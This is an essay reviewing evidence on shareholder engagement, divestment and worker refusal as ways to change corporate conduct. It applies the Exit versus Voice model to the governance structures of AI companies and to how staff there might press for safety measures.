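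Heeb and Kölbel avoided the problem with a randomised experiment. They worked with a firm that compiles stock market indexes, including several climate indexes that investment funds follow. These climate indexes require companies to have a science-based target, which is a plan for cutting emissions that the non-profit Science Based Targets initiative has checked against the Paris climate agreement. The firm wanted to write to companies without one but could only manage 300 letters, so Heeb and Kölbel chose 300 at random from 1,227 companies, keeping the mix of countries the same among those that got a letter and those that didn't.

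The index firm's chief executive signed the letters, which went to the chairs of the companies' boards. The letters explained the rule and asked each company to commit to setting a target by the end of 2022. Heeb and Kölbel looked up the results in the non-profit's public register, so the index firm had no say in what counted as a success. After a year, 21.0% of the companies that received a letter had committed, compared with 15.7% of those that received none. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the letters did nothing. The letters raised the likelihood of a commitment by about a third, although the 90% confidence interval runs from 6% to 64%.

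These figures also show that a success rate can be misleading. An investor keeping ordinary records would have counted 63 successes among the 300 companies. But if those companies had behaved like the others, about 47 of them would have committed without a letter, so the letter caused only about 16 of the successes, or one in four. The proportion will differ elsewhere, and it could easily be lower for an investor that chooses requests partly to improve its success rate. If a similar proportion applies to the older studies, a success rate of 18% might mean that engagement changed the behaviour of about one company in twenty.

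The experiment tested voice backed by a threat of exit. Companies that did not set a target would gradually lose weight in the indexes, reaching zero in 2030 according to slides that Heeb and Kölbel presented in December 2025. It was uncertain how much money was behind the threat, because funds that directly tracked the indexes held only about $100 million, but institutions with far more money had licensed them. The rule was public and also applied to companies that got no letter, so the experiment measures what an investor gains by telling a company about a threat it already faces. This fits the earlier argument that exclusion works better when a company knows how to end it, but it does not show what a request would achieve without a threat.

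The request was also easy to grant. A company could commit by sending a letter promising to set a target within 24 months, and the penalty for not following through was being listed as "removed" on the public register. Heeb and Kölbel left out 63 companies that Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition, was already pressing. That coalition focuses on the world's largest emitters, so the result may not apply to them.

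Commitments matter less than what companies do afterwards, and there is now some evidence on that. Kölbel and Heeb's *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a 2024 working paper, since updated, follows the same companies for longer. The letter raised the share of companies with a commitment or a target by 6.4 percentage points within two years. After four years it had also lowered reported emissions by about 18%, with no detectable effect on the companies' value.

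That second figure would be remarkable for a single letter, and it is hard to reconcile with the first. If only the extra 6.4% of companies had changed their behaviour, the average company's emissions would have fallen by about 6% even if all of them had stopped emitting altogether. Either the letter also affected many other companies, perhaps by getting those that would have committed anyway to start sooner, or the estimate is partly noise or reflects changes in how companies report. The effect on commitments is the more reliable finding.

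### Promises, disclosure and emissions

Derrien and colleagues tested how far engagement gets beyond paperwork. They took the companies that BlackRock engaged on climate risk in 2020 and 2021, and compared how they changed over the next few years with how other companies changed. They looked at four outcomes that call for increasingly costly action:

| What the company did | Change after BlackRock's engagement |
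|---|---|
| Answered a voluntary questionnaire about climate risk | 20 percentage points more likely |
| Committed to a science-based target | 4.4 percentage points more likely |
| Cut emissions per dollar of sales | Modest fall, about a tenth of a standard deviation |
| Cut total emissions | No detectable fall |

Shareholder engagement has less effect on actions that are more expensive for the company. BlackRock's conversations with companies seem to have produced a lot of disclosure, some promises and slightly lower emissions per dollar of sales, but the companies emitted about as much carbon as before. A company can lower that ratio by selling more, without cutting its total emissions.

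Selection bias could also affect these results, because BlackRock mainly targeted companies with high emissions, which were under pressure from many directions. But Derrien and colleagues found that the changes came soon after the engagements, that companies BlackRock had engaged only on social issues showed no such changes, and that the results held up when they excluded companies that other big investors or campaigners had also targeted. The effect on commitments is also close to the 5.3 percentage points in Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, where selection can't be the explanation. The finding that total emissions did not fall is less certain, because Derrien and colleagues could follow companies for three years at most, and a new plant or process can take longer than that.

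At companies it was engaging on climate, BlackRock was more likely than elsewhere to support the directors and less likely to support other shareholders' climate proposals. If a company did nothing, BlackRock engaged it again and began to withhold support from its directors. It did not sell its shares in the companies with the most climate risk, and it could hardly have done so, since most of its funds copy an index.

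### Emissions at companies with green owners

Studies of shareholder requests miss anything that shareholders achieve without making one. In *Divestment and Engagement* (2023), Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu instead tested whether a company's emissions fall when investors who care about emissions own more of it. They rewrote the paper in May 2026 as *Influence without Activism*. Opponents of divestment probably have more reason to quote this study than any other, and its two versions explain the main result differently.

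The investors are American public pension funds, which manage the retirement savings of teachers and other state employees. Their boards of trustees are partly political, because governors appoint many of the members. Kahn and colleagues treat a fund as "green" to the extent that Democrats control it, since Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to favour cutting emissions. They measure control by the trustees' parties and, separately, by the party of the state's governor. On the first measure, a fund that owns 1% of a company and has 60% Democratic trustees adds 0.6 percentage points to the company's green ownership.

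The current version of the study by Kahn and colleagues covers 29 funds, though an early summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Role of ‘Green’ Investors in Reducing Corporate Carbon Emissions*, gives the number as 24. The researchers matched the funds' holdings to official emissions records from 2010 to 2021 for 5,241 industrial facilities belonging to 685 companies. They followed each facility even when it changed hands, so a company could not appear cleaner just by selling its dirtiest plants.

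A simple comparison would again be open to selection bias, since green funds may prefer companies that are already getting cleaner. Kahn and colleagues therefore used two kinds of change that have little to do with any particular company. One comes from state elections. When a state elects a governor from the other party, its pension fund can become greener or less green without buying or selling anything, and a refinery a thousand miles away has no influence over the election.

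The other comes from the way pension funds balance their investments. Suppose a fund aims to keep half its money in public shares. If its property and private investments do well, they make up more than half of the total, and the fund buys shares in a broad range of companies to restore the balance. When a fund's other investments returned one percentage point more, it later held about 3% more of the average company's shares. Kahn and colleagues predicted from this relationship how much of each company the funds would own, and used the predictions in place of the real holdings.

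They found that when green ownership rose by one percentage point, emissions at a company's facilities fell over four years by about 3.6% on the trustee measure and 3.3% on the governor measure. Ownership by Republican-controlled funds had no clear effect. But green funds owned only 0.9% of the average company, so a rise of one percentage point would more than double their stake.

One limitation is that the predicted holdings still partly reflect the funds' own choices, because they start from what each fund actually owned a year earlier. This is less of a worry because the result holds when Kahn and colleagues remove lasting differences between facilities. But when they add up emissions by company, emissions also fall with Republican-controlled ownership, in some tests by more than with green ownership, although few of these estimates are statistically reliable. In the earlier version, Kahn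 and colleagues said they had no theoretical explanation for this. It is a real weakness, because the contrast between the two kinds of owner is the main reason to think that investors' views matter, and it appears only at the level of facilities.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that companies mostly cut emissions by producing less. Their evidence comes from power plants, the only plants that have to report their output. Power plants that cut emissions cut electricity generation almost one for one. Over a year, the change in emissions was about 55 percentage points lower at these plants than at other power plants, and the change in generation was about 53 points lower. But this comparison includes every power plant whose emissions fell, whoever owned it, so it shows how power plants usually cut emissions and only suggests how they respond to green owners.

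Even if the conclusion is right, the benefit to the climate may be smaller than 3%, because people still want the electricity and other plants will make up at least some of it. The study does not track which ones. Green ownership had no reliable effect on patents for clean technology or on emissions of lead and four other toxic substances, which investors seldom mention. Neither version of the study found more sales of polluting plants over four years, but the earlier version found more over one and two years when it measured control by trustees.

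### From "engagement" to "influence without activism"

Kahn and colleagues have changed their explanation of why green ownership matters. They based a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on a January 2024 draft. In the brief they wrote that "engagement reduced emissions; divestment did not", and that green funds had probably used both pressure and persuasion. By November 2024 they gave most of the credit to persuasion. In the 2026 revision they describe the funds as "non-activist" and suggest that managers may simply adjust to what their shareholders want.

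The paper's evidence has changed much less than its explanation. The November 2024 version already found that green ownership brought no clear increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. Its main support for engagement was a comparison between two groups of green funds. It called three funds, two in California and one in New York, "active" because they had filed the form that American investors use to lobby other shareholders before a vote. A one-point rise in these funds' ownership went with a 5.9% fall in emissions over four years, compared with 0.3% for the other green funds. The 2026 revision has the same two numbers but calls the three funds "largest", because they are also the biggest green funds in the sample.

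The data can't show which label is right. Managers may have responded to these funds because the funds talked to them, or because large shareholders are hard to ignore. Kahn and colleagues still think conversation plays a part, and a study they cite by Carleton and colleagues offers some independent support. It examined letters about governance that the pension manager TIAA-CREF sent to 45 companies in the 1990s. TIAA-CREF reached agreement with 98% of them, and in 70% of cases without a shareholder vote. But those companies had received a specific request, and Kahn and colleagues' pension fund study has no data on such requests.

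The finding that there was no activism is also less firm than the new title suggests. About 15% of companies in the sample received an environmental proposal in a given year. An extra percentage point of green ownership raised that share by an estimated one point, but the margin of error allows for a rise to 19%. The voting results depend on how Kahn and colleagues define a green fund. With the trustee measure, green funds were 6.5 percentage points less likely than other funds to support directors, which looks like pressure, but they were also less likely to support environmental proposals. With the governor measure, they supported directors about as often as other funds did and were more likely to support the proposals.

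So the study does not show that engagement works, because it has no data on requests made to companies. It has no data on divestment campaigns either. Green ownership in the study usually falls because a Republican has won an election or a fund has rebalanced its portfolio, and neither gives a company reason to think its investors are leaving in protest.

The study gives some support to keeping the shares. If managers pay attention to who owns the company, an investor, even one who has never written to the company, loses a little influence by selling to someone less concerned. The investor gains almost nothing in return if selling barely changes the cost of capital. Managers' attention to ownership would also make it harder to credit campaigners with a fall in emissions, because managers may have acted on what they thought shareholders wanted.

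A 3% fall in emissions is still a lot to attribute to an extra 1% of the shares. Kahn and colleagues found no similar effect for BlackRock and the two other largest index investors, which own far more of most companies. Derrien and colleagues detected no fall in total emissions after BlackRock engaged companies directly. Public pension funds may have clearer views than these investors, and their effect took two or more years to show up reliably in the simplest comparison. But the size of the effect is best treated as provisional until someone finds a similar one in another group of investors.

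### Which requests succeed

Kölbel and colleagues concluded in their review that the evidence for engagement was strong, and much stronger than the evidence for moving capital. That assessment was generous, since it relied on studies in which investors mostly judged their own success. The later experiment supports them on the direction of the effect, but suggests that it is much smaller than the success rates. The review is more useful on what separates successful requests from failures.

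Cost is the most consistent factor in whether a request succeeds. Requests about governance succeed more often than environmental ones, which tend to be more expensive to carry out, and requests for information succeed more often than requests to reorganise. A high success rate is therefore ambiguous, because an investor can raise it by asking for less.

Companies are also more likely to agree to a request when the investor owns more of their shares, or when several investors act together. Karakaş found that acting together helped most with environmental and social requests, where managers are harder to convince. In a later study that Kölbel and colleagues discuss, groups of investors did better when they included large, internationally known asset managers, and when the lead investor was from the company's home country. Barko and colleagues found a smaller benefit from acting together, and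 only on social issues.

Companies are more likely to agree to shareholders' requests if they have a reputation to protect, particularly if they sell to consumers who might switch to a competitor. They also need the capacity to make the change. A company that has granted one request is more likely to grant the next. This might be because it has learned to trust the investor, or only because some companies are always more agreeable than others.

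Much of an engagement's success may depend on people who had no part in it. Marti, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, reviewed 69 papers and argue that shareholders' influence builds up gradually as different investors add to each other's efforts. Religious investors and small specialist funds often make the most radical demands and help to set standards, while large asset managers mostly deal with companies one at a time. This fits the climate experiment, where the index firm could make such a simple request because a non-profit had already worked out what a good target was and kept a public list of companies that had one. If influence does build up this way, studies of the effect of a single letter or meeting will miss the earlier work that made it possible, and may overstate the influence of the last investor to write.

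The studies conflict on whether engagement succeeds more often at companies with good records or bad ones. Karakaş reports that success is more likely where a company has room to improve. Barko and colleagues found that companies with high ratings were more likely to comply, probably because they already had the staff and experience, while companies that had neglected these issues mostly continued to neglect them. Both findings could be true if the companies easiest to change are those with an obvious gap and the means to close it. Investors also need to consider the size of the changes, because large changes at 10% of the laggards can be worth more than small changes at half of the leaders. None of these studies measures size well enough to show which pattern is more common.

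## Who has to be persuaded: the Exit versus Voice model

Selling a company's shares usually changes little, and asking the company to behave better achieves somewhat more. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), a theoretical paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, suggests that this is because an investor who exits pays for most of the improvement personally, while a shareholder who wins a vote makes all the other shareholders pay too.

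### Clean and dirty companies

The model has entrepreneurs who set up companies, investors who own them and consumers who buy what they make. Once the companies are running, everyone learns that their technology pollutes. Each company can keep polluting and cause harm *h*, or spend a fixed sum *d* to become clean. The harm spreads so widely that no investor notices their own share of it. When *h* is larger than *d*, society is better off if the company becomes clean.

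Purely selfish investors would do nothing about the pollution. Broccardo and colleagues assume some people are "socially responsible", meaning that when they make a decision, they put a weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, on its effect on everyone else. Someone with a weight of 0.1 will give up $1 if other people gain more than $10.

To model voice, they let shareholders vote on whether a company should go clean, and the majority's choice binds it. Each shareholder votes as if their own vote will decide the matter, since it makes no difference otherwise. A shareholder who owns a fraction *a* of the company loses *a* × *d* if it goes clean, and votes for this if

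*λ* × (*h* − (1 − *a*) × *d*) > *a* × *d*

The bracket contains the harm that other people are spared, minus the money that the other shareholders lose.

Suppose going clean costs a company 10 and prevents 50 of harm to other people. A shareholder with 1% of the company loses 0.1. If they weigh that loss only against the harm, they vote clean when the weight they give to other people's welfare is above 0.1/50, or 0.002. A shareholder with half the company loses 5 and needs a weight above 0.1, fifty times as high. The published rule also counts the other shareholders' losses, which raises the thresholds slightly, to about 0.0025 and 0.11.

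The threshold falls as the stake gets smaller. In a company with very many small shareholders, it is practically zero, so the vote produces the best outcome for society if most of them care even slightly about other people.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could either pollute the Ohio River with PFOA, a toxic substance, or burn the waste. Burning it would have cost $19 million and spared society about $350 million of harm, but DuPont chose to pollute. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have voted for it only if they gave other people's welfare a weight above roughly 0.01. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents, and would have needed almost no concern for others to vote for burning. The calculation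 is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family was involved in the decision.

In this model, large shareholders are a problem because they bear so much of the cost of behaving well. Finance textbooks usually present them as a benefit, since they have a reason to monitor managers.

### What exit costs the people who leave

In the model, investors who divest hold only clean companies. This lowers the share price of dirty companies, and some managers switch to the clean technology to raise theirs. Companies keep switching until clean and dirty shares cost the same. But a clean company earns *d* less, so investors who divest get a lower return for the same price. Selfish investors buy more of the dirty shares, which offsets part of the effect of divestment.

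If a fraction *m* of investors divest, the fraction of companies that go clean is

*m* − *k* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *k* is larger when the clean technology is expensive and when other investors are happy to take on more shares. With *k* at 0.5, a tenth of investors divesting turns only 5.5% of companies clean, and half of them turns 37.5%. If *k* is above 1, small campaigns do nothing at all. With *k* at 5, no company changes until 80% of investors have divested, which is close to the threshold that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated by a different route.

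People also have to be willing to divest. If all companies face the same choice, nobody will divest unless some investors have a weight of at least three quarters of *d*/*h*. In the invented example that is 0.15, about sixty times the weight a 1% shareholder needs in order to vote clean. Exit can turn every company clean only if even the least concerned investor has at least that weight. *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's short summary of the paper, adds that with weights close to those seen in experiments, nobody divests unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

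Exit does better than voice when most investors are purely selfish. They win every vote, so voice achieves nothing. A determined minority that leaves may still make some companies clean, though it cannot do this for all of them.

Exit can also leave society worse off. Suppose going clean costs 10 but prevents only 9 of harm, so companies ought to stay dirty. The first people to divest pay a lot and achieve little, but divesting has more effect for the money as more people do it. Once nearly everyone has left, one more person can turn a company clean at a personal cost of as little as 7.5. Someone who puts a weight of 0.9 on strangers values the 9 of harm at 8.1, which is more than 7.5, so they have a reason to stay out. But the average cost of each clean company is still 10, which is more than the harm prevented, so society would be better off if everyone returned, even though nobody wants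 to return alone.

That trap arises only if investors care almost as much about strangers as about themselves, so it is probably not a common danger. Voice can also go too far. If voters ignore what their fellow shareholders lose, a 1% shareholder who gives strangers' welfare a weight of little more than 0.01 will support the same wasteful clean-up. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that critics often accuse activist shareholders of it.

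Some of the model's assumptions favor exit, namely that companies can see who has divested and that these people will not quietly buy the more profitable dirty shares once companies have switched. But the model treats people's concern for others as fixed, which Broccardo and colleagues call its biggest limitation. An exit campaign makes the news each time somebody famous joins, whereas a shareholder vote is reported perhaps twice. Exit might therefore persuade selfish people to care about others, or shame them into acting as though they did.

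### Who has the votes at AI companies

Only shareholders vote in the model. Staff at an AI company may own some of its shares, but their jobs normally give them no vote, so they have to persuade the people who have one. In late 2026, a small number of people held the votes at five of the leading companies.

| Company | Who has control | Their financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that appoints the company's directors | About 26% in October 2025 |
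| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; under the planned share sale, seven co-founders get 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | The trust has none; the founders have roughly 1.4% each |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet | Much smaller than their share of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Much smaller than his share of the votes |
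| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | The largest in SpaceX |

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than public investors get. A researcher at one of these companies might persuade hundreds of colleagues and most outside investors, and one or two founders could still outvote them.

OpenAI's arrangement dates from a restructuring in October 2025, which left Microsoft with a financial stake of about 27%, slightly larger than the Foundation's, but without the power to appoint and remove directors. The Foundation also has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. However, the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members at the time, so a researcher who failed to convince one would have gained little by appealing to the other.

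Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes control split between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members Anthropic calls "financially disinterested trustees", elects a majority of the board. A company owned by seven co-founders gets one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Any four of the seven can decide how to use that vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date.

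The trust has not always had a working majority on the board. In early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Anthropic is also a partial exception to the rule that staff have no vote. When the share sale is complete, employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of stock that can vote "only on certain limited matters". In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders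 and employees together can overrule the trust. If this is right, staff could help to remove a check on the founders or refuse and protect it, but they could not use these votes to order another month of safety tests.

### Votes without money, and money without votes

In the model, a voter's reluctance depends on how much of the cost falls on them, which depends on their financial stake. At several AI companies, voting power doesn't match financial stake. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $135 billion in June 2026, based on figures in Nolan (2026), but Google and Anthropic's other strategic partners mainly hold shares that have no vote unless the law requires one. The trust has no financial stake, so under the model, trustees who cared even slightly about the public would choose the outcome that is best for society.

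Anthropic's founders are closer to small shareholders than their voting power suggests. Each owns about 240 million of the shares on sale to the public, or roughly 1.4% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares are about 5%. In the invented example, someone with that stake and the deciding vote would need a weight of about 0.0035, compared with 0.11 for a half-owner. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would further lower the weight they need. Musk, who combines voting power with a large financial stake, is closer to the half-owner.

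These thresholds shouldn't be read as predictions. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, 1.4% of the company is worth more than $13 billion. The model treats losing a billion dollars as a thousand times worse than losing a million, and assumes that investors spread their money widely. A founder may have nearly everything in one company, including a career and a reputation. The comparison does suggest that a company controlled by its founders can still be open to arguments about safety. Founder control makes the company's decisions depend heavily on the beliefs of a few people, which could be better or worse than those of the shareholders they outvote.

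A founder with most of the votes can also stop a company that has gone clean from being taken over and made dirty again. In the model, a selfish buyer can profit from such a takeover. Small shareholders will sell even if they dislike the plan, because each expects the takeover to go ahead regardless and wants the higher price.

### When nobody agrees on the harm

Everyone in the model knows how much harm a company does. DuPont's harm could at least be estimated afterwards from court documents, but there is no comparable figure for the chance that an AI system escapes control or helps someone make a weapon.

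A footnote in Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's 2021 working paper *Exit vs. Voice* suggests that this matters less than it seems. In the condition for divesting, the harm is always multiplied by the weight *λ*, so a person who thinks the harm is half as large behaves the same as one who cares half as much. The voting rule lacks this equivalence because the voter subtracts other shareholders' losses from the harm before applying *λ*. In the invented example, a 1% shareholder who believes the harm is 8 rather than 50 will never vote to spend 10 on preventing it, however much they care about other people.

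An executive who rejects staff advice may think the danger is small or the proposed safeguard useless, rather than being callous. A test result might persuade such an executive where appeals to conscience will not, and staff are better placed than outside shareholders to supply that evidence. Staff can also be wrong about the danger, and a manager who hears many warnings has to decide which to believe.

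The model also leaves out self-interest, because it assumes that the harm to any one investor is negligible. An AI catastrophe could kill the people who control the companies along with everyone else. Even an entirely selfish controller who believed this was likely would have a reason to prevent it, so controllers' beliefs matter even more.

### When there is no vote to win

In the Exit versus Voice model, shareholders choose between two clearly defined technologies, and the company has to follow their choice. Decisions about AI safety seldom take this form. A researcher might want three more weeks of testing, a larger security team or a different threshold for releasing an AI model. Executives and managers decide these things, usually without asking the people who could replace them.

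Even bodies that exist to oversee a company may have no power over these decisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. A researcher who convinced every trustee that a release was too early would still depend on the trustees to advise the company or on trustee-elected directors to intervene. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees in October were the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

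In their short summary, Broccardo and colleagues say that engagement is infeasible when a company is privately held or when one person, such as Zuckerberg, owns a majority of the votes. They mean engagement by outside shareholders. Staff can work through ordinary management, and some of their successes have needed no shareholder's support. So a researcher choosing a company should ask who controls it, who decides on the work they want to change, and whether they could get that person to listen.

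### Rivals that would do the harm anyway

The most serious problem in applying the model to AI is competition. In the model, a company that goes clean produces as much as before and keeps its customers, so its rivals cannot sell more dirty goods. But an AI company that delays releasing a system to make it safer may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that does not wait.

Suppose, in the invented example, that rivals would cause nine tenths of the harm anyway. Going clean still costs the company 10, but now spares other people only 5 of harm. For shareholders who think only about the harm, both thresholds rise tenfold. The 1% shareholder now needs a weight above 0.02. The half-owner needs one above 1, which means caring more about strangers than about themselves. Under the published rule, nobody votes clean, whatever their stake and however much they care, because going clean costs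 more than the harm it prevents.

The nine tenths is invented. Nobody knows the true figure, which must differ greatly between safety measures. If a company fixes a fault that lets its model help with cyberattacks, competitors will not put the same fault into their own models in response, although some attackers may switch to those models. Better protection against model theft also keeps most of its value whatever other companies do. Rivals matter most when staff ask a company to give something up, such as training a more capable system, because the main effect may then be to change which company builds it first. Competition can also add to a safeguard's benefit, because rivals may copy one that proves cheap or popular.

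Anthropic's filing gives some idea of how the people in control see this. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it but will not slow AI development on its own, and it wants its other proposals for pacing development to apply across the industry. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Staff who want the company to slow down alone are therefore asking its leaders to give up what they consider essential to its survival. These leaders have an obvious interest in overestimating how quickly others would take their place, and they may be doing so. But if they sincerely believe that a less careful company would do the same work, concern for the public will not settle the matter.

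If shareholders in the model vote on all companies at once, rather than one at a time, going clean gives no company an advantage over another, and concerned shareholders again choose it whenever the harm exceeds the cost. Nobody has such a vote over the AI industry. Index funds own shares in both Alphabet and Meta, but the founders can outvote them. A government could impose a common rule or, if competition law allowed it, the companies could agree on one. For measures that rivals would undercut, staff may therefore achieve more by persuading their company to support a common rule than by persuading it to act alone.

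## Withdrawing labour compared with withdrawing money

Staff at an AI company rarely have a vote, but the company depends on their work. This may give them more power than an investor who sells shares, depending on how much the reasons divestment fails also apply to withdrawing labour.

Divestment fails mainly because money is plentiful and interchangeable, so another investor buys the shares at almost the same price. Leading AI researchers are few and have different skills, so a company that loses one may not find someone as good for the same pay.

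Unlike selling a share, resigning also takes something out of the company, because the person's work stops. In this respect it is more like a bank refusing a new loan, the kind of exit that hurt coal companies. Companies also can't store labour as they store money, so even a company whose past earnings may let it ignore investors for years needs its staff every week.

One reason for safety-minded employees to stay is that they may do the job more carefully than their colleagues, by testing for longer or reporting a fault that others would let pass. The company loses that extra care when they leave. Withdrawing money causes no similar loss, because a worried investor's dollar does the same for a company as anyone else's.

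### Paying more, hiring worse or going without

When some qualified people refuse to work for an employer, it can hire less qualified people, leave the posts empty, or raise its pay until enough of those who refused change their minds. Suppose a company needs 100 researchers and only 120 people in the world are fully qualified. The table shows how many researchers' worth of work it loses, depending on how many of the 120 refuse and how much of the job a less qualified substitute can do.

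| Number who refuse | Substitutes do 95% of the job | Substitutes do 60% of the job | No substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 80 | 3 | 24 | 60 |

The first 20 refusals do the company no harm, because they still leave the 100 willing, qualified people it needs. After that, the harm depends as much on how good the substitutes are as on how many people refuse. For example, 80 refusals do less damage if substitutes are nearly as good than 40 do if substitutes can manage only 60% of the job.

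The company might instead pay more. Suppose it pays $1 million per person, 40 people refuse, and 20 of them would accept $1.5 million. If everyone in the same job has to get the same pay, the pay bill rises from $100 million to $150 million, and $40 million of the increase goes to the 80 people who never objected.

The company's loss may also differ from the industry's. If the company fills the post by hiring from a competitor, the competitor then has a vacancy to fill, and so on until a company hires someone from outside the industry. The industry then loses only the difference between the person who refused and the newcomer. If the person who refused takes a job with a competitor, the industry may lose nothing. That outcome fails someone who wants AI development to slow down, but it could suit someone who wants the more careful companies to have the better researchers.

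### Whether people turn down money

Most evidence that workers care about an employer's conduct comes from ordinary jobs. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on websites where people bid for short jobs. In one, 434 American workers stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The 11% difference was only marginally significant, but workers with perfect ratings, who otherwise asked for more, gave up most of that extra pay when they had read about the gifts.

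In the other experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who saw nothing about the company's values bid $131 on average, while those who read that it wanted to be socially responsible bid $73, or 44% less. The gap shrank to around $30 when Burbano adjusted for the bidders' characteristics and left out extreme bids. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have contributed to the gap.

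In the first experiment, the workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for less pay. They may have done so because they expected better treatment, not because they were making a moral choice. An AI researcher who turns down a company over its safety record gets no such benefit.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The researchers randomly varied the wage each person was offered and whether they read about the firm's social aims. Mentioning the aims raised applications by about 24%, three quarters as much as raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately. But List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility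 Backfires*, found that such messages led 20% more workers to shirk.

Highly educated people seem to care most about how responsibly an employer behaves. Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023), in *Polarizing Corporations*, asked job seekers on a large Brazilian platform to rate invented job adverts. The job seekers had reason to answer honestly because the platform used their ratings to suggest real jobs. On average, they valued signs of responsible environmental, social or governance practices as much as a 10% rise in pay. In the paper's labour-market model, the value was about 15% of pay for skilled workers and just over 1% for unskilled ones. The model also implies that if every company adopted these practices, they would have no effect on who works where. Similarly, if AI companies all published similar safety promises, those promises would give researchers little reason to prefer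 one company over another.

The largest study of actual pay is *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), which covers Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The researchers asked 300 people to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors seemed, then compared pay in the top fifth of sectors with pay elsewhere. They focused on men, because the army had tested their reasoning and personality at enlistment, and compared men of similar ability in the same occupation and year.

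Men in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8% less. The gap was 13% in occupations found in almost every sector, and about 5% among men who moved between the two kinds of sector. Sectors differ in many ways besides their environmental record, but Krueger and colleagues found no sign that shorter hours or faster promotion explained the gap. Within industries, the company with the best environmental rating paid about 4% less than its peers. Companies also paid more in years when they received bad publicity over their environmental, social or governance records, which suggests that a scandal can make labour more expensive.

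In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) found that Swiss industries that people considered one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, after adjustment for differences between workers and industries. Since tobacco and weapons companies may pay well for other reasons, the researchers also created small labour markets in a laboratory.

In their first experiment, 240 participants could earn money by advising a stranger. The advice was harmless in some markets, but in others it had to be dishonest and was likely to cost a UNICEF malaria fund a donation. An earlier dice game had identified who would lie for personal gain. Of those participants, 91% applied for the dishonest work, compared with 62% of the rest. The refusals raised the wage for dishonest work by about 2.6 francs, above the roughly 2.9 francs that harmless work paid.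 Participants did fewer than four dishonest jobs in an average round, while the harmless markets settled at about six. The gap in pay lasted for all 15 rounds, even though the people who stayed out could see what the others were earning.

Through this price mechanism, refusal raises pay and reduces the amount of work done. The second experiment removed the effect on the amount of work by having computer players take any job that people refused. Anyone who accepted the harmful job could also give up a little pay to make it less harmful. People who cared only about consequences should have been as keen on this job as on a beneficial one, but the more honest participants still tended to avoid it.

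Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid harmful work largely because they don't want to be involved in it. That is a reasonable motive, but it means that even a large number of refusals isn't evidence that refusing changes anything. Their staying away also meant that the people in a position to reduce the harm cared less about it, on average. Surprisingly, those people still acted to reduce it quite often, and they gave up pay to do so more often than workers in the beneficial job gave up pay to do extra good.

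### What higher pay shows about a company's conduct

These effects look much larger than those of divestment. An 8% pay rise adds $8 million a year to a $100 million pay bill. Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline estimate is that divestment raises what a $100 million plant must earn by about $4,400 a year. This comparison overstates the effect of withdrawing labour, because the 8% reflects the preferences of a whole workforce over many years, and no campaign to make people refuse jobs has been shown to raise pay that much.

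More importantly, a pay premium does not show that the employer behaves any better. The company may pay more and carry on as before, as tobacco companies do. It has a reason to change only if changing would cost less than the premium and the people who refused to work there would notice and come back. None of these studies measured whether companies that paid more later reformed.

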